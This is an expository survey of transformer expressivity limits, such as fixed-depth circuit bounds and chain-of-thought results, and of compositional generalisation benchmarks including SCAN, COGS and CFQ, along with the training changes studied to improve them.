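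A group of people could do it faster. Any two neighbouring shuffles are equivalent to one combined shuffle. With eight shuffles, four people can combine the four pairs at the same time, two people can combine those results, and one person can combine the last two. This takes three rounds instead of eight. In general, *n* shuffles take log₂ *n* rounds, or about 10 for a thousand shuffles and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it eventually exceeds any fixed number of layers.

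Some tasks have methods that avoid this growth. To find out whether a light, initially off, is on after many flips of its switch, we can count all the flips at once and check whether the total is odd. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods of fixed depth exist even for combining shuffles of three or four objects, where order matters. The theorem doesn't apply to five objects. In 1986, David Barrington proved that combining shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log *n*. A transformer of fixed depth could therefore handle lists of every length only if TC⁰ and NC¹ were the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

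This limit leaves a lot of room at practical lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, constructed transformers that can combine *n* shuffles with

4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) The same construction works for any task that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can do by reading its input once.

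### Looking up two facts in one layer

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit on a single attention layer without relying on an unproved assumption. A prompt lists the mother of each of *n* people and then the profession of each of *n* possible mothers. The layer must then give the profession of John's mother. If *g* gives a person's mother and *f* gives a person's profession, the answer is *f*(*g*(John)).

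The layer has to put the answer in the vector for "John". Within one layer, that vector receives information from both lists at the same time, so it does not yet contain the name of John's mother, Helen, when it receives information about professions. The information about professions would therefore have to cover every possible mother.

There isn't enough room for this. A layer has *H* attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms working side by side. Each returns a weighted average made of *d* numbers, and the calculation needs one more number for the total weight. If each number has *p* bits, the list of professions can contribute at most *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. But describing an arbitrary function on *n* items takes *n* log₂ *n* bits, so the layer must get some questions wrong whenever

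*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*

If *R* is the difference between the two sides, the chance of a wrong answer, averaged over all functions and questions, is at least *R*/(3*n* log₂ *n*).

Suppose a layer has 12 heads, each returning 64 numbers of 16 bits. The left side is 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. With 1,024 people, the right side is 10,240 bits, and the theorem rules nothing out. With 2,048 people, it is 22,528 bits, so *R* is 10,048 and the layer must be wrong at least about 15% of the time. The guaranteed minimum error rate never rises above a third, even for very long lists. Peng and colleagues also point out that *g* hardly matters in the proof. The obstacle is how little information one layer can bring to one token, which would also make some single lookups difficult.

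A second layer removes the obstacle in this example, because the first layer can copy "Helen" to John's vector and the second can use it to look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound breaks down for multiple layers. Longer chains are harder. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) defines a task of composing *L* functions in sequence and proves that transformers with *L* layers cannot do it efficiently if each token receives information only from earlier ones, as in most chatbots.

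Peng and colleagues make a separate argument, from complexity theory, about networks with many layers. They think it largely explains why language models had trouble with logic puzzles and multiplying long numbers. The explanation is unconvincing for multiplication, because they treat it as evaluating an arbitrary circuit. That general problem is probably too hard for a transformer of fixed depth, but multiplication itself is in TC⁰. If a network can't multiply, the cause may well be its training.

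### Writing steps and repeating layers

When a network writes a token and reads it back, the token enters at the first layer, so a result that took every layer to compute can be the starting point for another full pass. In the shuffle problem, the network can write down the row after each shuffle, so it only has to apply one shuffle to get the next row.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth can evaluate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* steps. Each step gives the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the text so far, and the small network inside the layer computes the result.

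*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute. About log *n* steps add little. If each step is a single bit, log₂ *n* steps allow only *n* different texts, and a shallow circuit could check all of them in parallel. With a number of steps proportional to *n*, transformers can do the shuffles and every other finite-state task. If the number of steps may grow as any power of *n*, they can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of *n*. These constructions use a slightly modified version of the standard transformer, and running a large model for that many steps would often be impractical.

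Li and colleagues also trained shallow networks on the shuffles. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. Networks that wrote the intermediate rows solved the task well. Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same rows without being able to read them back, to test whether the rows helped only by giving the networks more to learn from. These networks failed, so the improvement came from reading the results back, as the theory predicts.

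Engineers can also add sequential steps without having the network write anything, by running the same block of layers several times. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a network can track *n* shuffles by repeating a block of eight layers about log₂ *n* times and then running a few more layers. A number of repeats that grows at the same rate is also enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph of *n* points, which is equivalent to following a chain of "A implies B" statements. The network works out which points are within one step of each other, then within two, four, eight and so on. However, this method needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, which is more than two million for a graph of 128 points.

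Repeating the block only partly lifts the limit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) gives the general reason. If a circuit of depth *d* can compute the block, a circuit of depth *r* × *d* can compute *r* repetitions of it. With log *n* repetitions, the network is therefore still equivalent to a fairly shallow circuit. Such circuits probably cannot solve every problem in P, and reasoning with the "if A and B, then C" rules is likely one of the problems they cannot solve.

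### Whether training finds the solution

These theorems are about which weights exist, but gradient training may not find them. Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks of 1 to 16 layers to imitate 19 simple machines. Each machine has a set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. The light switch and the row of five objects are both examples. The inputs were 100 symbols long, so a network using one layer per symbol would need 100 layers. Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers a "shortcut". A shortcut in this sense can be an entirely correct method, such as combining shuffles in pairs.

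Training produced such solutions. For every machine, including the shuffles of five objects, the best network from 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length. Memorisation can't explain this, because the networks were trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible. But training was unstable, and the networks were given the correct state after every symbol. When Liu and colleagues hid most of these states, the transformers often failed, while an LSTM, an older kind of network that updates its state one symbol at a time, still learned the task.

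The solutions were also less accurate outside the training range. On the light-switch task, accuracy fell when flips were more or less common than in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention counts the flips and a later part of the network has memorized whether each total is odd or even, so it fails on totals that were rare in training. If so, the network combines a sound general method with a small lookup table, which a test within the training range would not reveal. Transformers that wrote intermediate states and were biased towards recent tokens remained accurate on longer sequences.

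Theory and training agree more closely in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments. They trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on shuffles and measured the longest list each could handle with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their formula. Making the network wider helped much less, since doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. These results also come from the best runs, with the correct answer supplied after every shuffle.

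Some recent theory concerns learning itself. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) starts from questions that combine facts in the prompt with facts the network must already know. For example, if John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, on what day does John play? The network must already know that quarterbacks play football, because the prompt doesn't mention it. In the paper's mathematical version, the prompt gives *k* rearrangements of *N* items, and the network has to apply them in alternation with *k* hidden rearrangements that it must learn from examples.

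A transformer with log₂ *k* + 1 layers can represent the solution when *k* is a power of two. But Wang and colleagues proved that if all the training examples have the full length *k*, a broad class of learning methods needs a number of examples or computing steps that grows exponentially with *k*. This class is a standard stand-in for gradient descent. These methods struggle because getting some of the hidden rearrangements right does not improve the final answers, so the learner gets no sign of progress. Far fewer examples would contain enough information to determine the solution.

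Adding easier examples solves the problem. If the data also include chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of *N* and *k*, whether the easier examples come first or are mixed in with the rest. The proof is for a simplified transformer with some weights set in advance, but a standard transformer behaved the same way in a small experiment. It learned chains of length four from 100,000 mixed examples, and failed when trained only on chains of length four.

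Two other papers prove that training can succeed under certain conditions. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), whose full title ends "But Only with the Right Data", is about paths in graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) is about learning to write out reasoning steps in a way that carries over to longer problems.

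### Training a network to run programs

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a ten-layer transformer to run programs in MicroPy, a small language that can in principle express any computation. The prompt contains a program, and the network writes out the program's execution step by step. Each step either looks something up, such as the value of a variable, or rewrites an expression, such as replacing an "if" with the branch that applies. The network generates every step, but when a sub-calculation is finished, a separate program called PENCIL deletes the working and keeps the result so that the text fits into 4,096 tokens.

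The training programs were random and took at most 128 lines to execute. People wrote the test programs, which included binary multiplication and small logic problems and took up to 7,552 lines. The network got every token right on all 252 test programs. This is strong evidence that gradient training can produce a network that applies a fixed set of rules to unfamiliar programs, at least when it learns from correct examples of each kind of step.

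The result depended on those examples covering every kind of step. When the training data left out functions that take no arguments, the network made seven errors in 3,544 lines of a program that used one, and the program failed. Xu and colleagues report only one full training run, and the numbers in the arithmetic tests had at most ten bits. Although MicroPy is universal, the trained network can't run a program that needs more than 4,096 tokens of working memory.

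### Two common errors

A limit on one forward pass doesn't cover a model that writes out its steps, though people sometimes cite it against such models. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly excluded this case in 2022, because a network that reads its own output falls outside their formal model. A chatbot that writes a thousand tokens before it answers has made a thousand passes. Even when a model answers immediately, the limit matters only if the problem is long enough. A question that combines two facts is well within the reach of a network with dozens of layers, so if measurements show that models often get such questions wrong in one pass, the TC⁰ limit isn't the reason.

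The opposite error is to cite expressive power as proof of ability. "Transformers with a chain of thought can compute anything" means only that suitable weights exist, given enough steps and memory, not that a particular model has them. Weights that solve the logic puzzles in the SimpleLogic experiment exist, but training found different ones. Liu and colleagues' networks had enough layers to solve the light-switch task exactly, but failed when the number of flips was unfamiliar.

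## Testing on new combinations of known parts

Weights that solve a task may exist even if training never finds them, so researchers also test trained networks. In the classic test, every example combines a few parts according to known rules. Researchers train a network on some combinations and measure its accuracy on held-out ones. Every part has to appear in training, since nobody could work out the meaning of a word they had never seen. Many researchers also train the network from scratch so that they know everything it was trained on.

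The result depends heavily on which combinations researchers hold out of training. If they choose at random, most test examples closely resemble training examples. If they remove a whole kind of combination, such as every command that joins one particular verb to "twice", the network has to apply what it learned about "twice" from other verbs. A network that does well on the first test but badly on the second has learned the task in a way that doesn't carry over to new kinds of combinations.

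### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, for example:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" means doing something three times. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which include the LSTM.

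The best network, trained on a random 80% of the commands, got 99.8% of the rest right. One network reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. This is less impressive than it looks, because the network mostly had to join familiar pieces. Even with 2% of the commands in training, every simple command in the test set (one without "and" or "after") had already occurred in the training set, eight times on average.

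For the length split, Lake and Baroni trained networks on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. When they forced it to produce a sequence of the correct length, its score rose to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

The "jump" split is the best known. The network learns that "jump" on its own means JUMP, and it learns "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. It is then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right. Yet when Lake and Baroni held out combinations of "turn left" in the same way, several networks scored about 90%. A possible explanation is that LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurs in the answer to only one. The network's internal vectors fit this explanation. The vector for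 "run" was close to that for "look", with a cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 means that two vectors point the same way), but the vector closest to that for "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might need more evidence that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk", so they added some commands combining "jump" with other words to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" combinations was 38.3% with eight added commands and 88.4% with 32. A learner with a general rule for "twice" should not need so many examples.

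Networks with high scores could also fail in odd ways. One that did well on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Limited memory can't explain this, because the command it failed on is shorter.

*Rearranging the Familiar*, a follow-up from 2018, tested networks on new arrangements of words they knew from many contexts, and again found that the networks had not learned the rules. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes the networks as generalising in a fuzzy way, by similarity. But success on SCAN isn't very strong evidence either. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, asking networks to recover the command from the actions, and found that networks that do well on SCAN don't necessarily do well in reverse.

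*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reports that transformers surpass the original scores on the "jump" split, coming close to 100%, once the training data contains more verbs.

### COGS

SCAN covers very little of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a larger test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes

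cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

which means that there is a cat, x₁, and a smiling event, x₂, whose agent is that cat. The numbers give the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero. There are 24,155 training examples, and 21 kinds of new combination with a thousand test sentences each.

Eighteen of these kinds are lexical, meaning that a known word appears in a known structure where it has not appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalization as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three kinds are structural, meaning that the structure itself is new. In one, the training set contains "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but phrases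 like "the cake on the plate" are subjects only in the test, as in "The cake on the plate burned". The other two structural kinds nest clauses or phrases more deeply than any training sentence does.

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two recurrent networks. All three got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16–35% of sentences with new combinations of known parts, and almost none when the new combination was structural. The sentences they failed on included some nested three to five levels deep, which people can understand.

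Later systems raised the overall score without solving the structural problem. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists nine sets of results published up to 2022, with overall scores from 48% to 88%. In all nine, accuracy was zero when a phrase like "the cake on the plate" became the subject. A system can reach about 86% on COGS through the lexical cases alone, so its overall score is a weak measure of how well it handles new structures.

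Changing the training data can largely remove this failure in transformers. Moisio and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a version of COGS, and the models scored 1.7% on the subject case. When the training data included more kinds of noun phrase, but still not the tested arrangement, the score rose to 92.4%.

### CFQ and a measure of novelty

In SCAN and COGS, the researchers chose by hand which combinations to hold out. For *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues wanted a less arbitrary method. Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The network has to translate each question into a database query. A program generates the questions from a set of rules. The researchers call the individual rules atoms and combinations of them compounds. They try to keep the proportions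 of atoms the same in the training and test sets while making the proportions of compounds as different as possible.

To compare two sets, they use a quantity called the Chernoff coefficient:

*C*(α) = Σₖ *p*ₖᵅ *q*ₖ¹⁻ᵅ

Here *p*ₖ is item *k*'s share of the training set and *q*ₖ is its share of the test set. The coefficient is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the sets have no items in common. The two divergences are

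atom divergence: *D*_A = 1 − *C*(0.5), calculated over atoms

compound divergence: *D*_C = 1 − *C*(0.1), calculated over compounds

Suppose there are only four atoms, "who", "did", "direct" and "produce", and four compounds:

| Compound | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed …? | 45% | 5% |
| Did … produce …? | 45% | 5% |
| Who produced …? | 5% | 45% |
| Did … direct …? | 5% | 45% |

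Each atom makes up a quarter of the atoms in both sets, so *D*_A = 1 − 4 × (0.25⁰·⁵ × 0.25⁰·⁵) = 0. For the compounds,

*D*_C = 1 − 2 × (0.45⁰·¹ × 0.05⁰·⁹) − 2 × (0.05⁰·¹ × 0.45⁰·⁹) ≈ 1 − 0.12 − 0.72 ≈ 0.15

This is low, although the proportions are nearly reversed, because the small α gives most weight to whether a compound occurs in training at all. With α = 0.5, the result would be 0.40. If the first two compounds occurred only in training and the last two only in the test, *D*_C would be 1. (The real calculation also includes larger compounds, and weights them to avoid counting overlapping ones twice.)

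Keysers and colleagues used a program that assigns questions to the training and test sets one at a time. It kept atom divergence at or below 0.02 and raised compound divergence to about 0.7. One recurrent network and two kinds of transformer scored 97–99% on random splits of CFQ and 15–19% on these maximum-divergence splits. When they divided SCAN the same way, accuracy fell from about 100% to 1–6%. A typical error on CFQ was to leave something out, such as the word "female" in a question about a female film producer.

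These scores come from networks trained from scratch on about 96,000 questions, so they don't show how well a current language model would do. The claim that compound divergence captures why such tests are hard is of more lasting interest, but the evidence for it is mixed. On CFQ, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, and divergence predicted accuracy far better than differences in length did. But when Moisio and colleagues added new verbs and constructions to the training data in versions of SCAN, compound divergence and accuracy both rose. Divergence can rise because the test has moved away from the training data or because the training data has become more varied. The measure is therefore useful for comparing splits of one dataset, but a high value doesn't by itself make a test hard.

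### Five tests instead of one

A single accuracy score can reflect several abilities. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) separates five of them and demonstrates its tests on an artificial task in which the network carries out instructions on strings of letters. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C.

Two of the tests resemble the SCAN splits. To test systematicity, the researchers check whether the network can combine two words that each appeared often in training but never together. To test productivity, they give it sequences longer than any in training.

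The test for **substitutivity** introduces a synonym for a word and checks whether swapping the two changes the network's answer. In the easier version, both words occur equally often and in similar contexts. In the harder version, one of them occurs only in very short sequences, so the network has to recognise from the training answers that the two mean the same thing.

The **localism** test checks whether a network works out the parts of an expression before the whole. In arithmetic, replacing (2 + 3) with 5 does not change the value of 14 − (2 + 3). The test compares the network's answer to a whole expression with its answer when it is forced to process the parts separately first. If the answers differ, the network is using a more global method. That counts against the network in arithmetic, but less clearly in ordinary language, where the meaning of a phrase can depend on the rest of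 the sentence.

The last test, **overgeneralisation**, checks whether a network applies a rule to exceptions, as children learning English sometimes do when they say "goed" or "breaked". Hupkes and colleagues include training examples that break the rules and track how the network handles them during training.

Suppose the training data gives "E" as the answer to "repeat D E". A network that stored each example separately would produce "E" or, early in training, something arbitrary. If a network produces "D E D E" instead, it must have learned to do so from other examples, because training on this one pushes it towards "E". This mistake is better evidence of a rule than a correct answer to an ordinary training example, which the network may have memorised.

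When a network wrongly applies a regular pattern to an exception, that is still not proof that it contains a symbolic rule, since strong similarity to many regular examples could produce the same mistake. Researchers have argued about this using the English past tense since 1986. A good learner should get the exception right with enough training, so the absence of such mistakes at the end of training is not evidence against a rule.

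A network can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) used adapted versions of the tests to compare neural networks with models based on quantum circuits. The two kinds of model scored within 5% of each other on productivity and substitutivity, but differed by at least 10% on systematicity.

### Does the training set determine the answer?

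A wrong answer counts against a network only if the network had some way of finding the right one. Take an unfamiliar operator, ★, with one training example and one test question:

Training: ★ true = false
Test: ★ false = ?

The answer is "true" if ★ means "not" and "false" if ★ means "always false", and both meanings fit the training example. A network that answers "false" has only failed to guess which meaning the tester intended, so we can't infer from its answer whether it can combine what it knows.

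*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) turns this concern into a formal criterion. It considers problems that can be solved in steps along a tree. To evaluate "if true then not false", for example, one first works out "not false" and then passes the result to "if … then". The criterion uses a simple learner that already knows the tree and memorises which output each operation gives for which inputs. A split is fair if this learner gets the whole task right, so the training data has to include every input that each operation can receive. Since the simple learner is also given the result of each intermediate step, Geiger and colleagues think that networks should get those results in training too.

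A fair split can still contain new combinations. In one example, Geiger and colleagues use "if … then", "not" and an operator that leaves its input unchanged, which I will write here as "yes". Four training sentences are enough to determine the answers to four others:

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| if true then yes false | if true then not true |
| if true then not false | if true then yes true |
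| if false then not true | if false then not false |
| if false then yes true | if false then yes false |

The third training sentence establishes that "not true" is false, and the first establishes that "if true then false" is false. Together they determine that "if true then not true" is false, although the learner was never trained on that sentence.

Geiger and colleagues then built much larger fair tests, in which a network had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every", "some" and "not". Standard networks still failed. Only networks designed for this task reached high accuracy, and even they made mistakes. So unfair splits do not explain every failure, and a failure on a fair split is much stronger evidence than one on an unfair split.

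Taken literally, the criterion rules out most of the earlier tests. In SCAN's "jump" split, for instance, a lookup table has no entry for "twice" applied to JUMP. Moisio and colleagues read the criterion more generously, allowing a new input if it has the same logical form as familiar ones. That would allow "hedgehog" to appear as an object, but would still exclude all three structural cases in COGS, because "the cake on the plate" has a different logical form from "the cake".

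Moisio and colleagues think this criterion is too strict. They accept that a split that meets it is fair, but they think a split can also be fair without meeting it. Their main argument is that people can handle cases the criterion rules out. Their example is a sentence that begins "The fact that the hedgehog ate almost the whole cake", continues through the hedgehog's bedtime and the digging of her burrow, and ends "impressed Noah". Readers can understand it, though they have probably never seen a subject with exactly that structure. If the aim is for networks to generalise as people do, it is fair to expect the same of them.

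This is a good defence of the demand, but it doesn't settle what a failure means. The reader of that sentence has met many kinds of phrase in many positions. The COGS network was trained on "on the plate" only in objects, so restricting the phrase to objects might be a reasonable generalisation. English does have restrictions like this. Kim and Linzen point out that we can say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", even though other verbs allow both patterns. A failure on the cake sentence may therefore mean that the network lacks the experience or the preferences that lead people to the intended answer. The rise to 92.4% with more varied noun phrases suggests that lack of experience explained much of the failure. Success in such a case is stronger evidence, because the network found the intended generalisation when its training data also allowed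 others.

### What else can produce a misleading score

**A large language model may know a combination from pretraining**, its earlier training on general text, even if the test's own training set leaves it out. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, therefore want researchers to state whether the test differs from the pretraining data or only from the data used for later training. Moisio and colleagues describe an experiment in which pretrained models handled the COGS subject case without trouble when they had seen the relevant structure but not the test sentences. This performance is useful, but it is weak evidence of structural generalisation. Testers can check for this problem by searching the pretraining text or by replacing familiar words with invented ones. If accuracy falls sharply when only the words change, familiarity was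 probably helping.

Pretraining does not guarantee success, however. In the list that Wu and colleagues compiled, the pretrained transformer T5 scored zero on the COGS subject case. Its pretraining text presumably included many English sentences with such subjects, but it still had to learn to write the COGS formulas for them.

**The output format may cause the failure.** COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly, including the variable numbers, even though consistently renumbering the variables would not change the meaning. Wu and colleagues rewrote the formulas in equivalent forms and retrained the networks. Removing the "x" and the underscore from variable names raised a transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on one lexical case, in which a name learned in isolation appears as an object. This gain shows that the original score partly measured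 how well the transformer handled the notation.

But the new format has to preserve the meaning. One popular version of COGS has no variables, so its representation of "A zebra needs to walk" could also mean that one zebra needs a different zebra to walk. Wu and colleagues argue that high scores on this version are partly illusory, because it removes some of the variable binding that made the task hard.

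**Results may differ between random seeds.** A seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Kim and Linzen trained each architecture five times, and overall accuracy on new combinations had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points. The spread can be much larger on a single case. On the COGS subject case, networks trained on one of Moisio and colleagues' training sets averaged 55.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Hupkes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on combining lookup tables in which only a very small fraction of the trained networks behaved compositionally.

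Researchers can detect this problem only by repeating the training with new seeds. They cannot conclude from one failed run that the architecture lacks the ability or that the next run would fail, or from one success that the training method is reliable.

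## Finding which training produces composition

When a transformer fails to combine what it has learned, the cause could be its architecture or its training. Researchers can separate the two by changing only the training. If the same architecture fails after one kind of training and succeeds after another, the architecture alone did not cause the failure. Researchers have changed what the network practises, how varied its examples are, how long it trains and the order of the examples.

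### Practising on thousands of small languages

Ordinary training on SCAN uses a single language, in which "jump" always means JUMP. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, instead trained a small transformer on 100,000 artificial languages, so that it had to work out what the words meant in each one. Learning how to learn new tasks in this way is called meta-learning.

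Each language had four words for coloured circles and three function words that acted on them. A program chose the meanings at random. The network received a query and up to 14 study examples in one string, and training adjusted the weights to make the right answer to the query more likely. During testing the weights stayed fixed, so the network could learn a new language only from the examples in its input.

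In the test language, which was not among the training languages, "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "lug" means BLUE. The function words work as follows:

- "fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" is RED RED RED.
- "blicket" puts the word before it on both sides of the word after it, so "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN.
- "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED.

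One of the harder items is "wif blicket dax kiki lug". "Kiki" applies last and swaps the outputs of the parts on either side of it. The left part gives GREEN RED GREEN and the right part gives BLUE, so the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. The fourth colour word appears only on its own in the study examples, like "jump" in SCAN, but all ten queries combine it with function words.

Twenty-five people took the same test online, with the study examples on the screen throughout. They answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any they had studied. In about a quarter of their errors, they gave one circle for each word, as if there were no function words.

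The best of ten training runs got every answer right when the network gave its most probable response. Lake and Baroni identified that run by its results on the same task, so the average of 92.9% across all ten runs is a fairer figure. When they instead sampled answers according to the network's probabilities, the best run scored 82.4%, close to the human score, and made some of the same kinds of error as people. It did so partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like errors into the training answers at about the rate people make them.

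They also applied the method to SCAN and COGS by repeatedly swapping the meanings of words of the same type, so that "jump" did not always mean JUMP. The table gives error rates for the same transformer with and without this swapping.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
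| COGS, lexical cases | 6.08% | 0.87% |

This is strong evidence that the failure on "jump" came from the training. The researchers did help the network somewhat by deciding which words could exchange meanings. The practice also did not help with SCAN's length split or the three structural cases in COGS, where the error rate was 100%.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes another network with similar practice, which did well on combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples. GPT-4, which had no such special practice, scored at most 58% on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023, and 14% when the examples were in random order instead of sorted from short to long. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

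### Where the practice stops helping

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network trained only on correct answers. They kept the rules of the test language and the form of the study examples but generated 100 new query strings at random. They tried each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 strings correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

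One of the difficult strings means "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour whose word appears only on its own in the study examples. The correct answer is BLUE BLUE BLUE RED BLUE RED. The network could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which has the same form, but got the red and blue version right only 46% of the time. Although the colours are arbitrary labels, its accuracy was 62% when green was held out and 16% when yellow was.

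Lake responded to an early version of this finding by suggesting, in a private email, that Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffle the study examples in case the network had trouble with one particular order. They did, and accuracy on the string rose from 46% to 64%. With yellow held out, it rose to 41%. So the order explained only some of the failures, and a network that had learned the rules shouldn't depend on the order anyway. Lake's later essay with Griffiths and colleagues, which is not a reply to these tests, argues that neural networks can become more compositional with the right incentives and practice, and acknowledges that a gap between networks and people remains.

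Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the meaning of "thrice" to "repeat *n* times". The rules in training had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a circle two to eight times, less reliably as the number grew, but it couldn't learn to repeat it once or nine times. It failed even when the query was one of the study examples and it only had to copy the answer.

The network may have failed at nine only because it never saw an answer with more than eight circles in training and so couldn't write a longer one under any rule. This doesn't explain the failure at one, since the study examples contain plenty of one-circle answers. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any rules of length four. It could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though it had practised with three and five.

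These results are compatible with a test in Lake and Baroni's supplement, in which the network learned 26 rules that were absent from its training, with over 99% accuracy. One such rule turns "A fep B" into B B B A B B A B. All 26 rules have length eight, and training included other rules of that length, whereas the simple patterns that the network failed to learn had unfamiliar lengths.

Woydt and colleagues found another reason for caution. Of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni set aside for validation, 179 used a combination of function rules that had already appeared in training under other names. Accuracy on these languages averaged about 95%, but on the worst three it was 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst one, the only example of the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", and the network often treated the two words as the same.

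Neither group of critics tested people on the new items. Goodale and Mascarenhas suspect that people who had practised with three and five repetitions would have no difficulty with four. This seems very likely, but the claim that the network is less systematic than people relies on that assumption. The claim that the network's success depends on the range of rules in training, however, has direct support.

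### More data, or more varied data

If the problem lies in the training, more data might fix it. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, generated millions of questions like those in CFQ and trained transformers of one size on sets of about 10,000 to 900,000 of them. Even with the most data, the error rate at a moderate compound divergence of 0.2 was about ten times that on a random split. More data of the same kind did help, though slowly, and the error rate on the harder splits was still falling after it had levelled off on the random ones.

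Redhardt, Akram and Schug argue in a 2025 paper, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, that scaling can produce composition if training covers the parts well enough. This condition makes the effect of scale hard to separate from that of variety, because a larger collection of natural data usually also contains more kinds of combination.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to name two attributes of each picture, such as a digit and its colour. They chose how many combinations to show the network for each attribute value, so they could separate the effect of adding more pictures of the same combinations from the effect of adding new combinations.

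Adding pictures did little to help. When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, quadrupling the number of pictures still left accuracy 60–80% lower on unseen combinations. But this is not a fair test, because if every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, the data can't show which label refers to the shape and which to the colour, however many pictures there are. Showing each digit in two of three colours is a better test, and accuracy in naming digits still fell by about 78% on the unseen combinations.

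Adding combinations worked much better. When training covered between a quarter and three quarters of all combinations, accuracy on the rest was 60–80%. Above three quarters, accuracy exceeded 90% on most datasets. The researchers chose when to stop training by looking at the test results, so these figures are somewhat inflated.

The networks' internal vectors changed as well. With high coverage, the vector for a combination came close to the sum of one vector for each attribute:

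*u*(red square) ≈ *u*(red) + *u*(square)

If this holds exactly, three combinations determine a fourth:

*u*(blue circle) = *u*(blue square) + *u*(red circle) − *u*(red square)

Uselis and colleagues proved that with vectors of this kind, and some further conditions, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough. But the networks developed this structure only after training on most of the combinations. Large pretrained image models such as CLIP had part of the structure. They did better than networks trained from scratch but still made errors on new combinations.

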